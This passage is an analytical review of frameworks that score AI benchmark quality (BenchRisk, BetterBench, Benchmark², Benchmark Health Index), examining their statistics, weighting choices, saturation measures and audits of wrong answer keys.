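| 14 | 0.53 | 45% |
| 24 | 0.40 | 70% |

With 14 shared benchmarks, the comparison would miss a fairly strong relation more often than detect it. Even an observed correlation of zero would be compatible with true values from about −0.53 to 0.53. McGregor and colleagues first write that the frameworks "may be independent" and then explain why they are independent, but the data support only the first claim.

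Rating errors make a real correlation between two frameworks' scores harder to detect. A framework's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between benchmarks. The expected correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For example, if the true correlation were 0.6 and the reliabilities were 0.6 and 0.7, the expected correlation would be only 0.39, which is not statistically significant even with 24 benchmarks.

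Another possible explanation is that one framework is wrong, for instance because BenchRisk's experts misjudged the severities or because BetterBench gives too much credit for paperwork. The correlation can't show which explanation is right, but the teams could narrow them down by comparing their answers on practices that appear in both lists, such as whether developers report the uncertainty of their scores. If the teams disagreed about the same practice on the same benchmark, rating error would be a large part of the problem. If their answers matched and only the totals differed, the cause would be the remaining criteria or the weights.

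A strong correlation would have been weak evidence for the frameworks, because BenchRisk borrowed criteria from BetterBench, Anka Reuel worked on both, and both teams relied mainly on developers' own documents. A benchmark with thorough documentation and a faulty answer key could score well on both. These shared influences should make the scores more similar, so it is a little surprising that no relation is visible. Explaining this would require more benchmarks.

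### What happens to BenchRisk's ranking under other formulas

A framework can also give conflicting results when its scores are combined in different ways. Besides the mean and the minimum that McGregor and colleagues publish, the table gives two alternatives, calculated from their whole-number scores. The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of the five scores. A very low score reduces it more than it reduces an ordinary mean, and a single zero makes it zero.

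| Benchmark | Rank by mean | By mean without longevity | By geometric mean | By minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ARC-AGI-Private | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| WinoGrande | 3 | 2 | 10 | 18 (tied) |
| BBQ | 4 (tied) | 4 | 20 (tied) | 20 (tied) |
| BIG-bench Hard | 8 (tied) | 14 | 4 | 3 (tied) |
| BIG-bench | 18 | 20 (tied) | 12 | 5 |

WinoGrande ranks third by mean score but eighteenth by minimum score because it scores 4 on longevity. BIG-bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks from BIG-bench, ranks higher by minimum than by mean because its lowest score is a relatively high 24.

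Longevity is the lowest of the five dimension scores for 21 of the 26 benchmarks, so ranking benchmarks by their minimum score is close to ranking them by longevity. McGregor and colleagues think most academic developers were pursuing a goal other than longevity. Longevity should matter a lot to a regulator who wants to use the same test for five years, but it may matter little to a company that wants a benchmark for one private decision this month.

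Changing the weights in an ordinary mean has a smaller effect. WinoGrande beats BIG-bench Hard on every dimension except longevity, where it trails by 24 points. If the other four dimensions share the remaining weight equally, BIG-bench Hard overtakes WinoGrande only when longevity gets more than 41% of the weight, about twice its share in the published mean.

AILuminate's position is much more secure. It outscores ARC-AGI-Private on all five dimensions and scores at least as high as 18 of the other 25 benchmarks on every dimension, so no choice of weights can put any of those 18 above it.

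The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is a guide to indices that combine many statistics into one number, such as rankings of countries. It advises the makers of an index to recalculate it with different reasonable weights and formulas and to report how far the results move. It also warns that an ordinary mean lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another more than a geometric mean does. For BenchRisk, this could mean printing a range of ranks beside each benchmark, which would be narrow for AILuminate and very wide for WinoGrande.

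Such a test should include the conversion of each dimension to a scale from 0 to 100, because the conversion also sets weights. If the failure modes for one dimension have a total severity of 5 and those for another have a total of 15, removing one point of risk adds 20 points to the first dimension's score but less than 7 to the second's. Because the mean weights both scores equally, a developer who removes that point from the first dimension raises the overall score three times as much.

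### BetterBench's equal weights

Reuel and colleagues weight every criterion equally, so documentation makes up 58% of the usability score, implementation 33% and maintenance 9%, based on the criterion counts in their plain-language brief.

Suppose benchmark A averages 12 points for implementation, 6 for documentation and 12 for maintenance, while benchmark B averages 4, 12 and 5. B scores slightly higher on usability, 8.7 to 8.5. If the three stages had equal weight, A would lead 10 to 7. A would be the better choice for someone who needs working code and a maintainer who answers emails.

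Every "n/a" also shifts these weights. If five of the 11 implementation criteria don't apply, documentation's share of the usability score rises from 58% to 68%. This is hard to avoid when a framework covers very different kinds of benchmarks, but it makes small differences between benchmarks' totals less meaningful.

BetterBench's threshold for a reasonably good benchmark is a score of 10. A benchmark can reach it by fully meeting two thirds of the criteria and completely failing the rest, which could include the most important ones. Reuel and colleagues publish the score for each criterion, so users can choose their own weights or set a minimum for the criteria they consider essential.

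### Benchmark²: scores from models' answers

Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, scored 15 benchmarks using the answers of 11 models from four families. Their score has three parts:

- Peer agreement is the average Kendall's tau between the benchmark's ranking of the models and the rankings from other benchmarks in the same field. It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.
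- Discrimination measures how far apart the models' scores are. It equals the standard deviation divided by the mean, multiplied by the square root of the share of model pairs that are more than two percentage points apart.
- Alignment measures whether larger models do better than smaller ones in the same family. An inversion occurs when the smaller model answers a question correctly and the larger one doesn't. The score is e^(−12 × inversion rate), so it is 1 when there are no inversions.

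They combine the parts as follows:

quality = 0.3 × (peer agreement + 1) ÷ 2 + 0.3 × discrimination + 0.4 × alignment

AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, comes first. The models averaged 19.4% with a standard deviation of 14.8 points, and 51 of the 55 pairs of models scored more than two points apart. Discrimination is therefore (14.8 ÷ 19.4) × √(51 ÷ 55), or 0.74. With peer agreement of 0.52 and alignment of 0.85, the total is 0.228 + 0.222 + 0.340 = 0.79.

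Some of that discrimination may be due to chance. With 30 problems, each is worth 3.3 points, so the two-point threshold excludes only exact ties, yet the score of a model that solves a fifth of them has a standard error of about 7 points. Dividing the spread by the mean also favours hard tests, because a 10-point spread gives 0.5 when models average 20% and 0.125 when they average 80%.

Alignment favours hard tests too. The smaller Llama model solved none of the AIME problems, so it could not succeed where the larger one failed, and the Llama family scored a perfect 1.00. SIQA, a three-option multiple-choice test of social understanding, is at the other extreme, with an alignment of 0.23. That score corresponds to an inversion rate of only 12%, which guessing can produce. If a large model is right 55% of the time and a small one guesses, the small one will beat it on about 0.45 × 1/3, or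 15%, of the questions. Qian and colleagues instead attribute the low score to problems in the test's design.

### Rewarding a shared error

Scoring a benchmark by peer agreement assumes that the other benchmarks are mostly right. Suppose five mathematics benchmarks rank three models, and four of them reject correct answers that are not in a particular format. If the models that are better at mathematics are worse at formatting, those four benchmarks could rank the models in reverse order. Each faulty benchmark would then score 1 against the three other faulty ones and −1 against the fifth, for an average of 0.5. The fifth benchmark, which has the correct ranking, would average −1. Repairing one of the faulty benchmarks would lower its peer agreement from 0.5 to −0.5.

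Benchmarks can share errors because their developers often reuse one another's questions, as Bean and colleagues found, and because models may have trained on several of the most popular tests. Qian and colleagues acknowledge the circularity and respond by using widely adopted benchmarks, averaging over several, and adding the other two measures. Averaging helps when the benchmarks' errors are unrelated, but choosing popular benchmarks does not protect against an error they share.

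Peer agreement has much less influence on the final scores than its 30% weight suggests. It varies only from 0.52 to 0.79 across the 15 benchmarks, and converting it to a scale from 0 to 1 halves that range. It can therefore change the final score by about 0.04, compared with 0.20 for discrimination and 0.26 for alignment. AIME 2024 ranks first despite having the lowest peer agreement.

### Errors that automatic scoring leaves in place

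Some of the figures in *Benchmark²* are inconsistent. The formula pools inversions across the four model families, so a benchmark's overall alignment must lie between the lowest and highest family scores. For MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the family scores run from 0.51 to 0.57, but the main table lists an overall alignment of 0.36. A value in the correct range would raise the benchmark's quality score from 0.51 to between 0.57 and 0.60, and its rank from 14th of 15 to about sixth.

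The main table's alignment score also falls outside the paper's 95% confidence interval for 14 of the 15 benchmarks. This may be partly because the team used a multiplier of 12 when calculating the intervals. With a multiplier of 6, ten of the 15 scores would fall inside their intervals.

Qian and colleagues tested their measures by using discrimination and alignment to select about 35% of the questions. The shortened benchmarks ranked models much as the full ones did, with a tau of 0.93. Random selection achieved 0.91 ± 0.04, so using the measures added little to this result. It did produce more stable rankings than random selection (0.69 versus 0.59). It also improved discrimination, but the team had selected questions partly for that.

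They also tried the shortened benchmarks on three models they had not used for selection. These models moved by one place in the ranking on average, which suggests that the method works beyond the original 11, though all three share an architecture with models in that group. Success still means matching the ranking from the full benchmarks, whose quality is in question, so a shorter test that reproduced a biased ranking would pass.

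### The Benchmark Health Index

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, ran no models themselves. They collected published scores from the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026, and kept the 158 benchmarks with results for at least three models. Their index combines discrimination, headroom (which they call anti-saturation) and impact:

index = 0.326 × discrimination + 0.357 × headroom + 0.316 × impact

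Discrimination combines the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 2% of the observed range with the spread of the middle 80% of scores. Headroom is mainly the distance between a perfect score and the models' average, with more capable models counting for more. A fifth of it comes from a projection of where scores will be in 30 days. Impact depends on which models' developers report the benchmark:

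impact = √(combined ability of models with a reported score ÷ combined ability of all models)

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, comes first. It scores 0.66 for discrimination, 0.63 for headroom and 0.77 for impact, which gives an index of 0.685.

Headroom and impact require an estimate of each model's ability. Zhu and colleagues use the rate at which a model beats others on every benchmark except the one they are scoring. This stops a benchmark from vouching for itself, but it doesn't remove errors that the benchmark shares with the other 157. They then adjust the estimate for the number of results available:

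ability = win rate × (ln(1 + n) ÷ ln(1 + N))^¼

Here n is the number of other benchmarks with a score for that model, and N is the total number of other benchmarks. A model with a win rate of 0.6 gets an ability of 0.53 if its developer reports 20 results and 0.57 if it reports 60. The adjustment is small, but a company can use it to raise its model's estimated ability by publishing more results.

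Zhu and colleagues set the three main weights with a statistical method called CRITIC. A part of the index gets more weight if benchmarks differ widely on it and it overlaps little with the other parts. This spares the team from arguing about weights, but how much benchmarks differ on a part doesn't show how important it is. If nearly every benchmark had an equally bad answer key, a measure of answer-key errors would get almost no weight.

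The method hardly matters here because the weights come out close to equal. CRITIC is slightly more stable than equal weights when Zhu and colleagues add random errors to the scores, but equal weights preserve the ranking slightly better when they remove 60% of the models, with a correlation of 0.930 against 0.926. They nonetheless describe CRITIC as consistently more stable.

### Do popular or older benchmarks score higher?

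An index that counts adoption could simply reward popularity, so Zhu and colleagues compared each benchmark's scores with the number of models that had results for it. The correlation was 0.91 for impact, as the formula makes likely, but only 0.28 for discrimination and about zero for headroom. It was 0.47 for the whole index, so popular benchmarks tend to rank higher, but popularity alone doesn't determine their rank. A user who doesn't care about popularity can leave out the impact score.

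Older benchmarks tend to score lower, even though they have had more time to spread. Among benchmarks less than a year old, 36.6% reach the top quarter of the index, compared with 21.6% of older ones. Among benchmarks from the most recent six months, however, the older ones score higher, probably because developers need time to adopt a new test.

These figures are good evidence against a lasting penalty for new benchmarks, but they don't show that new benchmarks are better. Headroom raises the scores of tests that models have not yet mastered, and developers usually design new tests to be hard. The sample also leaves out benchmarks with results for fewer than three models, so a new test that nobody adopted can't lower the average for its age group.

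In another check, Zhu and colleagues compared seven benchmarks that experts widely regard as saturated with five that still appear in recent reports on leading models. The saturated group averaged 0.225 on the index, and the other group averaged 0.605. The gap is large, but headroom and adoption largely define the two groups, and the index already includes both. Zhu and colleagues accept that this is only face validity, meaning that the results look sensible, and that they have no independent measure of benchmark health.

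### One benchmark, four rankings

The two automatic frameworks can disagree as sharply as the two that rely on human raters. BIG-bench Hard ranks fifth of 15 in *Benchmark²* and 141st of 158 in the Benchmark Health Index. Both ranks make sense given the models tested. For *Benchmark²*, Qian and colleagues tested fairly small models, whose scores ranged from about 30% to 90%, so the benchmark separated them well. The newer models in the Benchmark Health Index sample mostly score close to the top, which leaves little room to tell them apart. BenchRisk ranks the same benchmark eighth by mean and third by minimum, for reasons unrelated to how well it separates models.

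Eight benchmarks appear under the same name in both BenchRisk and the Benchmark Health Index. The correlation between their ranks by BenchRisk's mean and by the index is approximately zero. Humanity's Last Exam is first of the eight in the index and sixth in BenchRisk, while WinoGrande is first in BenchRisk and fifth in the index. Eight cases are too few to show that the two rankings are independent, because a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.74 to be significant. But the formulas clearly differ in purpose, since the index rewards difficulty and adoption while BenchRisk rewards precautions against misleading results.

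Different purposes can't explain every such conflict. In *The Hazards of Scoring the Quality of Clinical Trials for Meta-Analysis*, Jüni, Witschi and colleagues (1999) applied 25 scales, all meant to measure trial quality, to the same 17 trials. The trials compared two forms of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, in surgical patients. With six of the scales, the newer form looked better only in the low-quality trials, which suggested that its advantage was an artefact of poor research. With seven others, it looked better only in the high-quality trials. With the remaining 12, the effects were similar in both groups. A reviewer's conclusion about the drug could therefore have depended on which scale they chose.

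Someone who uses a framework to pick trustworthy benchmarks for comparing models runs the same risk. Jüni and colleagues recommended that reviewers examine the safeguards relevant to their question individually instead of relying on a total score. In their data, the safeguard that mattered was keeping the people who assessed the patients from knowing which drug each had received. When the assessors knew, the trials exaggerated the benefit of the newer drug by about 35%. Likewise, a company worried about leaked test questions can check BenchRisk's record of who has access to them, whatever the benchmark's overall rank.

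## Comparison with what later became of the scored benchmarks

When two frameworks disagree about a benchmark, later events can sometimes show which was closer to the truth. A framework's authors can't decide whether an auditor will find wrong answers in a benchmark they rated highly, or whether models will master it within six months. They do choose the framework's criteria and weights, and they may also choose the flaws in an experiment with deliberately damaged benchmarks.

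Later events test a framework only if its scores were final before those events happened. A team that already knows which benchmarks have failed may let that knowledge affect its severity estimates, even if it is trying to be fair. For BenchRisk, the cutoff is probably May 2025, because the last web page visit that McGregor and colleagues record is dated 13 May. Judging by Stanford's later copy of the data, the scores have not changed since publication.

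### BenchRisk's comparison of seven benchmarks

McGregor and colleagues checked whether benchmarks with high longevity scores had lasted longer. They used the seven benchmarks that reported a human baseline and were at least a year old. For each, they found the best model score at release and the first model score above the human baseline. They then rescaled the results so that 0% was the best score at release and 100% was a perfect score.

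In a hypothetical example, the best model at a benchmark's release solves 40% of the questions, and the first model to beat the human baseline solves 85%. The second model has closed (85 − 40) ÷ (100 − 40), or 75%, of the gap between the release score and a perfect score. The time between the two results measures how quickly models caught up with the human baseline.

ARC-AGI-Private has a high longevity score of 52 and fits BenchRisk's prediction. Models improved comparatively little on it between 2019 and mid-2024, and faster on the other six benchmarks. McGregor and colleagues call the sample far too small for conclusions. Even if longevity scores were unrelated to how fast models improve, ARC-AGI-Private would have had a one-in-seven chance of showing the slowest improvement.

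The comparison is also retrospective, because ARC's makers had published the benchmark's history before the BenchRisk team rated it. The result shows that the scores are consistent with what the team already knew, which is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

Passing the human baseline is also a poor test of whether a benchmark is finished. Suppose the best models start at 40% on two benchmarks, and people score 55% on one and 95% on the other. To pass people, models must close a quarter of the gap to a perfect score on the first benchmark and 92% of it on the second. The second will probably last longer by this measure even if its developers protect it no better. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, point out that human baselines are often missing or inconsistent, and that a benchmark may still separate models that have passed the human baseline.

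### Exhausted or compromised?

A benchmark can stop being useful because models have improved. McGregor and colleagues cite *Killed by LLM*, a public list of benchmarks that language models have largely solved. UMBC Center for AI's *Benchmarks that have been killed by LLM based systems* (2025) explains that a "killed" benchmark no longer marks the frontier of AI but may still be a useful tool.

BenchRisk defines reliability as the ability to inform decisions, so it matters why a benchmark's scores rise. Suppose models go from 40% to 95% on a mathematics benchmark in a year. If they trained on leaked questions, the scores misled the benchmark's users, but if they learned the mathematics, the scores were accurate throughout and the benchmark became too easy. The time to pass the human baseline could be the same in both cases.

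New questions of the same kind can help distinguish between the two explanations. A model that solves 95% of the old questions and 93% of the new ones has probably learned the skill. If it solves only 60% of the new ones, and they are no harder than the old ones, it has probably just learned the old questions.

ARC-AGI offers a real example, but its three sets of puzzles are easy to confuse:

| Set | Access | BenchRisk longevity score |
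|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone can download it | 9 |
| Semi-private | ARC lets it run on outside servers and tries to stop developers from logging or viewing it | Not scored |
| Private | ARC controls it tightly and uses it for competitions | 52 |

In December 2024, ARC and OpenAI announced a score of 88% on the semi-private set, which ARC had newly drawn from the same distribution as the private one. OpenAI's system used almost unlimited computing power. McGregor and colleagues adjusted for this and put the score at 53%, close to those of the best competition entries.

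Models have since mastered the first version of ARC-AGI at ordinary cost or close to it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported a verified score of 97.5% for Anthropic's model in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives 98.5% for the company's own model. The verified figure would normally be stronger evidence, but both support the same conclusion here.

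Whether 52 was a good prediction for the private set depends on whether longevity means staying uncompromised or staying difficult. The puzzles may never have leaked, in which case ARC's precautions worked. But models still got better at that kind of puzzle, so the benchmark no longer separates the best ones. Anyone testing the framework has to choose between the two meanings before looking at the results.

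### Saturation in a larger sample

Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text benchmarks, including 11 that BenchRisk had scored. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably distinguish the top models. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the uncertainty in that gap:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

saturation index = e^(−R²)

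An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. Akhtar and colleagues describe values of 0.7 or more as high, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

The result depends heavily on how the framework calculates uncertainty. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, its formula treats a test with n questions as if it had only √n. GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, has 198 questions, so it is treated as having about 14. Its top five scores range from 82.9% to 87.7%, and the standard error is about 13 points, which gives an index of 0.88. With the usual standard error for 198 questions, about 3.6 points, the same scores give an index of 0.16, which counts as low.

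Akhtar and colleagues tested this choice across their sample. The benchmarks mostly kept their order (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same category out of five. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that nearly half the benchmarks are saturated.

The paper gives enough detail to set five of BenchRisk's longevity scores beside this outcome.

| Benchmark | BenchRisk longevity | Saturation according to Akhtar and colleagues |
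|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | 52 private, 9 public | Unsaturated |
| BIG-bench Hard | 28 | Unsaturated |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 0.22 (low) |
| GPQA Diamond | 5 (for GPQA) | 0.88 (high, calculated from the top scores) |
| TruthfulQA | 0 | 0.55 (moderate) |

The pattern slightly favours BenchRisk, but Humanity's Last Exam was new and very hard, so its low saturation is weak evidence of how well it will last. Some of the outcomes are also doubtful. For example, BIG-bench Hard ranks near the bottom of the Benchmark Health Index because newer models have nearly mastered it. The verdict on ARC-AGI also doesn't match the latest scores on its first version, though Akhtar and colleagues may have included a later version, and they warn that many leaderboards leave out new models.

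Across the whole sample, a benchmark's age and the size of its test set predicted saturation most consistently. Private test sets showed no measurable benefit, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. That is too few to show whether secrecy, which earns many of BenchRisk's longevity points, works. Even if none of the four had been among the 29 benchmarks with high saturation, chance alone would have produced that result about 6% of the time.

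Anka Reuel co-wrote BenchRisk and was also a lead author of the saturation study, so this comparison is not a fully external test of BenchRisk.

### Audits of wrong answers

Auditors have looked for wrong answers in several of the benchmarks that BenchRisk scored, which allows a rough check of its correctness scores.

The most thorough audit is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which covers the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts checked the questions, and several models attempted them repeatedly. Internal experts then decided which questions were sound and passed 668 unchanged. Two independent teams proposed repairs for questions that seemed fixable, and 1,143 revised questions passed a further review. The remaining 689 are still uncertain.

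Some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the explanation that accompanies an answer, so 1,143 is not the number of wrong answers. The number of questions with a fault that affects scoring can be estimated from the models' scores. GPT-5.2 gained 38.04 points on questions with a revised problem or answer, and 9.95 points on the whole text-only set. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, questions with a revised problem or answer make up 9.95 ÷ 38.04, or 26%, of the set. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models in the results table, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

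The repairs could favour models to some extent, because Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as supporting evidence. The team also works at Alibaba, which makes two of the models they tested. However, human experts made the final decisions, and an earlier audit also suggested that many of the original answers were wrong. In July 2025, Andrew White of the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong.

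Estimates for MMLU are much lower. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of models' reasoning, cites an error rate of about 6.7%, with errors concentrated in virology, professional medicine and college mathematics. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) matches a sample of MMLU questions with MMLU-Redux, an expert review of part of the benchmark. The experts had marked 9 of the 373 matching questions (2.4%) as flawed, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3% to 4.5%. The sample may have contained few questions from the most error-prone subjects.

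A psychologist who specialises in mathematics assessment reviewed GSM8K questions for *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025). Many of the faulty answer keys treated exponential processes, such as depreciation, as linear. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses patterns in models' answers to find suspicious questions, which people then check by hand. In one GSM8K problem, the correct answer is 240, but the reference solution effectively has a character eat one apple a day.

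| Benchmark | BenchRisk correctness | Evidence and method | Finding | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 36 | Expert review in MMLU-Redux, and a rate cited in *Lie to Me* | 2.4% of a matched sample; about 6.7% cited for MMLU | MMLU-Redux appeared before the scores |
| GSM8K | 41 | Specialist review, and statistical screening with manual checks | Confirmed wrong answers and recurring types of error | After |
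| Humanity's Last Exam | 41 | Zhai and colleagues' review by experts and models | Faulty problem or answer in about 26% of text-only questions (calculated) | After |
| GPQA Diamond | 70 (for GPQA) | A remark in *Lie to Me*, not an audit | "Substantially lower" error than MMLU | Unclear |

MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam have similar correctness scores, but Humanity's Last Exam has about four times MMLU's error rate, even using the higher MMLU figure. Humanity's Last Exam scores 41 for correctness, only slightly below the average of 46 for all 26 benchmarks. Users therefore shouldn't read BenchRisk's correctness score as an estimate of how many answers are wrong. GPQA's high score fits the remark about its low error, but this is weak support because no error rate is given.

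The mismatch doesn't refute the correctness dimension, because that dimension covers more than wrong answers. It also covers companies that build the evaluator into their products and questions written by language models. A benchmark can have a poor answer key and still be well protected against both problems. A fairer comparison would use only the failure modes that concern wrong answers. McGregor and colleagues publish detailed results for every benchmark, so outsiders could check whether Humanity's Last Exam lost points on those.

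BenchRisk probably shares an author with Humanity's Last Exam too, although its results table doesn't mark the link. The exam's long list of contributors includes an "A. Reuel" beside an "M. Lamparth", and Anka Reuel and Max Lamparth both worked on BetterBench. Favouritism is still an unlikely explanation for the exam's score, because 41 is middling.

Auditors should also ask whether errors would change a user's decision. In Zhai and colleagues' main results, all seven models scored 8 to 12 points higher after the revisions, but their order stayed the same, apart from a broken tie. A user could therefore have picked the best of the seven from the original benchmark, but would have greatly underestimated how many expert questions a model can answer. BenchRisk exists to prevent bad decisions, so it should predict how errors affect decisions as well as how many wrong answers a benchmark contains.

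### How audits choose their questions

Auditors often start with questions that models get wrong. OpenAI did this in February 2026 with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix bugs in real software and automated tests check the fixes. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of those 138 problems had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

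The 59.4% error rate applies only to the 138 audited problems. The 82 problems with errors make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500. The benchmark's true error rate could be higher, because the auditors didn't examine the problems that models usually solved, and some of those could have tests that accept wrong solutions. A company also has more reason to investigate its model's failures than its successes.

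BenchRisk had not scored any version of SWE-bench, so this audit can't confirm or refute any of BenchRisk's scores. Relying on later events is difficult in practice because audits tend to cover the benchmarks that developers currently care about, which a framework may not have scored.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) audits cybersecurity benchmarks by flagging questions where at least half the models choose the same answer and the key disagrees. A language model with access to authoritative sources then checks the flagged questions. It confirmed that the key was wrong in 23.8% of those it checked and found that it was right in 65.4%. Because these questions were selected by flagging, the 23.8% shows how often a flag was correct and can't be applied to the whole benchmark.

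Screening can also miss most errors. In the MMLU sample, the automatic signals in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* flagged only two to four of the nine flaws experts found. Auditors need a random sample to estimate an error rate, even if screening finds individual errors faster.

### A fair test of a framework's predictions

Researchers could design a stronger test in advance. They would score a new group of benchmarks, deposit the scores and the exact version of the framework with a third party, and name one outcome for each dimension. For BenchRisk, the outcomes after two years might be:

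| Dimension | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Longevity | The gap between models' scores on the old questions and on new ones of equal difficulty |
| Correctness | The share of randomly chosen questions for which the benchmark would mark a right answer wrong, or a wrong one right |
| Comprehensiveness | The share of relevant tasks, listed by outsiders, that no question covers |
| Consistency | How much a model's score changes when someone repeats the test |
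| Intelligibility | The share of intended users who draw the right conclusion from the results |

Benchmarks that models exhaust by learning the skill would then do well on longevity. Researchers who also care whether a benchmark stays difficult could record saturation separately. Some benchmarks would still be unsaturated when the study ended, and dropping them would remove the longest-lived ones. The researchers should count these as having lasted at least two years, much as medical researchers count patients still alive at the end of a trial.

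The auditors should come from outside the framework team and should not know the scores. *From Small to Large* (2026) shows how part of this could work. For an audit of medical questions, its team mixed 552 questions that models had missed or disagreed on with 60 random ones that every model had solved. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, saw neither which group a question came from nor the models' answers. A second reviewer was told to defend the published answer key, and 125 of the 136 initial objections survived. A test of BenchRisk should use human experts for at least some of the questions, because a model auditor may share the errors of the models under test.

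Each benchmark would need a reasonably large random sample of questions. With 200 questions and a true error rate of 5%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a benchmark like MMLU from one like Humanity's Last Exam.

The number of benchmarks matters more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 between scores and outcomes, a study would need about 29 benchmarks. For a correlation of 0.3, it would need about 85. Errors in the ratings or the audits would raise both numbers. BenchRisk currently has 26 benchmarks, just short of 29 even if all of them were suitable.

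The framework should also predict better than information anyone can look up. Akhtar and colleagues found that age and test-set size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Benchmarks with documented quality problems were also more often saturated, but they were about 20 months older on average than the others. If BenchRisk's longevity score predicted saturation no better than age and test-set size, a user could check those two facts instead of the 196 mitigations.

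If the scores are published before the audits are complete, a developer who sees a low correctness score may repair the answer key. The framework's prediction would then look wrong because the developer had acted on the score. To avoid this, the researchers could withhold the scores until the audits are complete, or audit the version of the benchmark that the framework originally scored.
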